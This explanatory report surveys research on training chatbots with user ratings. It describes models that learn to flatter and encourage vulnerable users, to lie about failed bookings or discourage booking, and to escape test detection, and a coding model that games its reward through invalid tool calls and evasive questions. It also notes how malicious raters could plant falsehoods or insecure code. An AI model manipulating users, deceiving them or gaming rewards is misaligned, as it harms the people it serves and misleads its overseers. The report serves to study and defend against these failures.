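Suppose 98% of a chatbot's users give it an average rating of 7 out of 10, and the other 2% give it a 3 because it won't encourage their gambling. After training, it does encourage their gambling, and they give it a 9. The overall average rises from 6.92 to 7.04. A developer who saw only this average would conclude that the update was a small improvement.

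Reading random conversations might not help much either. If the model treated 2% of users badly every time, a reviewer who read 100 conversations would find two bad ones on average, and none about 13% of the time. Test prompts with no information about the user may never trigger the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests one. Another checks whether the model praises an argument or a poem more when the user claims to like it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and those trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from it.

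The harmful behaviour carried over to some other settings. For example, the model trained on action-advice lied about bookings, which it had not been trained to do. The tests apparently missed the harmful behaviour because they measured the wrong things. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen models stayed within about four points of the original on standard sycophancy tests, even though their endorsement of at-fault posters had risen by 6 to 25 points.

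The model's written reasoning is an unreliable warning sign. When Williams and colleagues had a therapy-talk model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning", but caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer.

### Two attempts to prevent the harm

Williams and colleagues first mixed safety data into every round of training. They took the data from two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers and split it into liked and disliked examples. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set. In therapy-talk it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests without fixing their behaviour towards users, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the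 model safer than it was.

They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple yes-or-no question, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, removing anything rated above 2. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected conversations in training as disliked examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and none solved the problem in all four environments.

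In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll gives the example of someone who wants tickets for an international film festival. The model warns that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first. This is harder to recognise as deception than a false confirmation, and the user may never find out that the booking failed. The judge missed much of this behaviour, even though it could see the error and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

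The filter failed differently in therapy-talk and political-questions. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, and the model trained only on borderline cases that the judge considered acceptable, but it became harmful anyway. This is probably because the slightly more validating replies among those cases still got higher ratings, and the model extended the pattern to replies worse than any it had trained on. Removing every bad example is therefore not enough if the remaining ratings still favour milder forms of the same behaviour.

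Replacing users' scores with a model's grades may not remove the incentive either. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a grader that was not told what the user wanted or given instructions about agreement. Endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty was 13 points higher when half the users sought validation than when none did. The difference was 17 points when the users' own reactions were the reward. The grader could read the users' replies, so a pleased user probably still raised the grade.

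### How far the simulations apply to real people

The simulated users had instructions to reward harmful answers. In the overspending conversations, the model playing a gameable user was told that this person wanted the chatbot to support the decision to overspend. The booking tool always failed, and the chatbot's instructions said that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. In action-advice, trying something harmful led to a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from such users, but not how many real people behave like them.

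Williams and colleagues reply that they were not trying to measure how common the problem is. If 2% of users are enough to cause it, their argument requires only that a small minority would plausibly reward bad advice. Repeatedly retraining a model on real people's reactions would be expensive and, in conversations about addiction or violence, hard to justify ethically. They also cite another team's study, in which training on human judgements taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. The models had no information about those evaluators, who were outsiders, and Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to manipulate.

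Evidence from real users supports part of this reply. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants clearly preferred a chatbot that validated them unconditionally. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. They also saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. A vulnerable user isn't necessarily gameable, and one in 300 is well below 2%, but the effect in the therapy-talk experiment showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users shrank.

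It is harder to say whether larger models would behave the same way. Gemma 2, with 27 billion weights, is small by commercial standards, and OpenAI and other developers combine ratings with other reward signals, whereas Williams and colleagues did not. Stronger safety training might delay the behaviour for longer, but a more capable model might be better at recognising which users would reward the behaviour. The GPT-4o update shows that a commercial model can become sycophantic after training that includes ratings, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had targeted particular users.

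### What this means for user weighting

A test for bad faith can miss gameable users because they rate sincerely, and perhaps consistently. Someone who wants encouragement to gamble might rate answers about recipes and spreadsheets as reliably as anyone else. If one in ten of this person's ratings looked suspicious, per-user removal with a threshold of 0.3 would not remove them, and soft PURR might keep even the harmful rating. Both methods could also miss users who praise a model for answering requests it should have refused.

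A scheme could still catch some gameable users by accident. On a therapy-only chatbot, a user who always rewarded validation would often disagree with a reference model trained on sound advice, and the developer might drop all of that user's ratings. But the filter in therapy-talk already removed bad examples by a similar comparison, regardless of who gave the rating, and the model still became harmful. Removing whole users would help only if it also removed the milder ratings that favour validation.

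When most users share the same weakness, weighting their feedback can make the problem worse. If nine out of ten people give a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation, and the tenth gives a thumbs-down after finding out it was false, a reference model trained on their ratings would count the thumbs-down as a mistake.

After his talk, someone asked Carroll whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could leave their feedback out of training. He thought it might be possible, because the traits that made a user vulnerable sometimes appeared in the trained model's written reasoning, but he had no tested method. Filtering this way would mean assessing users' vulnerability instead of their honesty, which requires sensitive conclusions about their health or dependence. It would also discard their feedback on ordinary mistakes. In therapy-talk, it might remove the reward for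 targeting vulnerable users, but in booking-assistance it would have to exclude every user.

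## What other protections do developers use?

Some protections don't require developers to judge whether a user is honest or vulnerable. A developer can limit how much ratings count in training, teach safe behaviour from other data, test each new version, undo a bad update, and choose which conversations to train on. Meta and Cursor have published details of how some of these protections work in live products.

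### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can add a heart emoji to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to earn more hearts. Users add a heart to only about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers assembled a million examples, 10% of them with a heart, and trained a reward model on them to predict which replies would get one.

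Meta limited the role of hearts by combining this reward model with two others trained on expert annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and one for safety (0.3). It made three versions of the chatbot, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users and also ran offline tests.

| Result | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
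|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score (offline) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations (offline) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the milder version and 28% in the stronger one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person can send many.

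The goodbyes were a side effect of training on hearts. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The stronger version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. According to the paper's introduction, the method earned up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that gained 28% scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

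The hearts model also tended to score proper refusals low, because users seldom react warmly to them. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this made little difference. They therefore left most of the data unchanged, including adversarial examples, and relied on the safety reward to correct the bias. This worked only partly, since safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point. One reason may be that each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts. The safety model scored replies to adversarial prompts, but not the replies to ordinary prompts that the hearts model scored highly.

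Combining rewards mainly protects against users who sincerely approve of bad answers, and it reduces the effect of noise. It offers less protection against a malicious user who promotes a false claim. The hearts model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and there is no reason to expect a safety model to penalize a harmless-sounding lie.

### Using signals only to rank answers

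Another Meta team was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

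They concluded that these models of user signals were unsuitable for direct optimisation, because of four biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead. The reward model then favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. This matches the goodbyes that Han and colleagues found.
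- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation, without assessing the reply.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation helps to predict the next rating, so the reward model gives it too much weight and the latest reply too little.

Nie and colleagues therefore used the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as additional scores in rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer trains on the best one if its score is high enough. The candidates all follow the same conversation, so a bias towards certain types of conversation or moods affects them equally and doesn't change their ranking, but the biases towards long answers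 and friendly endings remain.

Ranking also limits how far a biased signal can move the model in one round. Suppose a chatbot says goodbye in 1% of its replies and goodbyes always get the top score. If the developer samples four replies to each prompt and trains on the best, goodbyes will make up about 4% of the new training examples. If the model learns to match that rate and the developer repeats the process, the share reaches about 15% after two rounds and 47% after three. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four replies, but over roughly 10,000 training steps. The number of rounds and the weight given to the user signal may therefore matter more than whether the method counts as ranking or as direct optimisation.

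### The failure of version 12

Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version. They measured progress partly by win rate, how often a reward model rates a new version's responses above the old version's. Most of the successful versions had win rates between 50% and 65%. The twelfth had a win rate of 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones.

Meta tracks engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people use the characters, and engagement depth, which reflects how much they use them once they start. In the live test, V12 raised breadth by only 0.05% over the previous version and lowered depth by 2.9%. The better versions had raised breadth by several percent and depth by more than 10%. V12 had learned to write responses that scored well without engaging people more, and its use of emojis had risen sharply.

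The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. This is a rule of thumb based on very few launches. V12 is only indirect evidence against training on user signals, since the main reward came from annotators. It shows that a developer can over-optimize against any reward model, including one built from carefully collected judgements.

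Giving user signals a smaller role reduces the effects of noise, malice, and sincere approval of harmful answers. In this product, however, users' behaviour mattered again at the end of the process, because Meta judged each version by engagement. A version that kept lonely people talking by flattering them could do well on that measure. The team's list of its most important quality metrics covers preachy replies, needless refusals and emojis, but not flattery.

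Two steps in the same team's data selection could help against malicious users, though they have other purposes. The team limits each character to 3% of the conversations and uses clustering to remove prompts that closely resemble one another. These steps might weaken a campaign that used one character or sent hundreds of nearly identical prompts, even if nobody identified the attackers. Attackers could respond by varying the characters and prompts they use, and the team did not test the steps against an attack.

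### Teaching safe replies separately

A developer can also decide how the model should behave in certain situations and teach it that behavior directly. The public version of BlenderBot 3 relied on a safety classifier that replaced unsafe replies with a stock message. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues tried to make the model itself produce safe replies.

The researchers used an updated classifier to find unsafe chatbot messages from the public website, then trained the model to give a safe reply instead, such as "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" When they used only one stock reply, the model also changed the subject in harmless conversations. They therefore wrote several templates and inserted a name or topic from the user's last message. They also added harmless conversations in which the stock reply was a bad example, and used the Cringe loss to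 make the model less likely to give it there.

The table gives results for the version with 3 billion weights. The last column covers the most adversarial test conversations.

| Safety training | Judged good by the reward model | Overlap with expert replies | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 17.48 | 59.8% |
| Unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 12.27 | 64.8% |
| One stock reply | 39.7% | 13.82 | 99.4% |
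| Varied replies | 87.7% | 15.59 | 99.4% |
| Varied replies, penalised in safe conversations | 90.4% | 17.18 | 99.6% |

Penalising unsafe replies without offering an alternative made the model incoherent, probably because it had too few examples of what to say instead. The full method raised the share of safe replies from 59.8% to 99.6%. The reward model's score did not change, and overlap with expert replies fell only slightly.

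Without this extra training, the model was slightly less safe than the original baseline, which scored 64.2%, even though its reward model had learned from safety data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model also covered many other qualities and approved some unsafe messages. A general approval score can therefore be a poor substitute for specific safety training.

The 99.6% figure probably overstates how well the method works. The same classifier selected the unsafe messages for training and judged the final replies, and a reply that asks to change the subject is almost certain to pass. The test doesn't show whether a rude user with a reasonable question would get an answer. The description of the full-size model's training doesn't mention the stock replies, so the results for that model can't confirm that the method works at a larger scale.

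This protection addresses both users who maliciously try to provoke abuse and users who enjoy it and sincerely approve. The developer chooses the correct reply, so a thumbs-up can't change it directly. But the developer must know in advance what kind of reply is unsafe, so the protection would not stop false financial news or insecure code unless someone had anticipated them and built a way to detect them.

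### Testing before release

Tests protect against noise only if their own labels are reliable. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare pairs of responses, then trained reward models either on pairs where all three agreed or on the choices of one annotator picked at random. Both kinds of training worked about equally well, raising accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on test pairs where the annotators agreed. But when the test pairs had only one annotator's label, accuracy rose from 59.0% to at most 60.2%, because the noisy test labels hid most of the improvement.

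Reliable labels also become outdated. One of the team's reward models, trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024, was right 72.5% of the time on that September's data but 57.5% on December's, not much better than guessing. A developer who relies on trusted annotators has to keep paying for new judgements as users' conversations change.

Before each release, Meta tests the new model on prompts kept out of training. The model must also pass automated safety tests and a review by a red team, people who deliberately try to make it misbehave. Meta then usually gives the new version to about 10% of users for a week, while another 10% keep the old one. A staged rollout like this limits how many people a bad version can reach.

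These checks are best at catching faults that affect many conversations, whatever the cause. A lie that an attacker plants about one subject is much harder to find, because few test prompts are likely to concern that subject. Live tests that measure only users' reactions also miss harmful answers that users like, as happened with GPT-4o.

### Updating every few hours

Cursor releases new versions of two models several times a day, so it can't test each version for a week. Its reports describe the checks it can still run.

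The faster one is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users give feedback by accepting or rejecting its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

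0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when acceptance is unlikely. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers mostly gained from fewer interruptions.

Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, still goes through automated tests in each five-hour cycle, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench. Cursor also monitors the model's behaviour in use, according to a post by Jackson and colleagues that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026.

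The post describes two faults in the reward. One involved the calls Composer sometimes has to make to tools, for example to read a file. Cursor used to discard examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. Any data filter that drops certain examples can similarly remove the penalty for the behaviour in them.

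In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward. By contrast, Meta's thumbs-up model scored clarifying questions too low.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such faults easier to find, because people with work to do notice when a model cheats. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward reflects what users really want. This condition fails when users approve of something harmful. For example, a programmer may keep an edit for months without noticing its security flaw, while the edit counts as a success.

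Neither post discusses malicious users. Someone who wanted to promote insecure code could accept it repeatedly in a project created for the purpose. Cursor's automated tests might catch the result if they check for that type of flaw, but the posts don't list what the tests cover.

### Undoing a bad update

If a developer releases a harmful version, it can return to an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works whether the cause was noise, malice or sincere approval, but only once someone has noticed the harm. Frequent updates also make it harder. If Cursor released a version every five hours and discovered a planted flaw after a week, about 34 versions could contain it. Returning to the last clean version would also discard a week of legitimate improvements.

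Provenance records show which data trained each version and where it came from. With them, a developer could find the first affected version, remove the suspicious ratings and retrain from that point. The reports on Composer, Tab and CharacterFlywheel do not describe such records or a rollback procedure, though the companies may have both.

Tracking where feedback came from can conflict with privacy. For example, Anthropic separates feedback from user IDs, which makes it harder to find everything that one attacker contributed.

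### Consent and the choice of data

The major companies all publish rules about which conversations they may use for training. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but does not use Temporary Chats. It does not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic uses consumer chats if the user allows it, and may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. It excludes Incognito chats and promises not to use deleted conversations in future training.

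Google may train its AI models on a user's chats with its Gemini chatbot when a setting called Keep Activity is on. If the user turns it off, Google does not train on future chats unless the user sends feedback, according to the privacy notice quoted by ConductAtlas. Google adds that its activity settings don't control how it processes chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

Meta may train on messages that people choose to share with its AI features, according to its *Privacy Matters* (2023, updated November 2025). For chats in which a business answers customers with Meta's AI, Meta states that it may use both feedback and messages to improve its AI.

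Google's exception for feedback resembles OpenAI's. Anthropic may also train on conversations that its business customers rate, according to its policy for commercial products.

Asking for consent protects users' privacy, but it doesn't keep out hostile users, because anyone who wants to influence the model will gladly agree to share data. It could also increase the share of hostile data. If 1% of users are hostile and half of the honest ones opt out, about 2% of the remaining users are hostile. Consent doesn't remove careless or harmful ratings, though a developer can screen the conversations it is allowed to use. Meta says it removes duplicates and low-quality content from training data and applies safety safeguards. This could reduce noise and some kinds of abuse, but Meta doesn't specify whether it checks for coordinated false ratings.

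The OpenAI and Anthropic policies do not mention malicious raters. They also don't disclose how many ratings the companies train on, whether the companies limit one account's influence, or whether they compare ratings with trusted labels. These omissions aren't evidence that the companies lack such defences.
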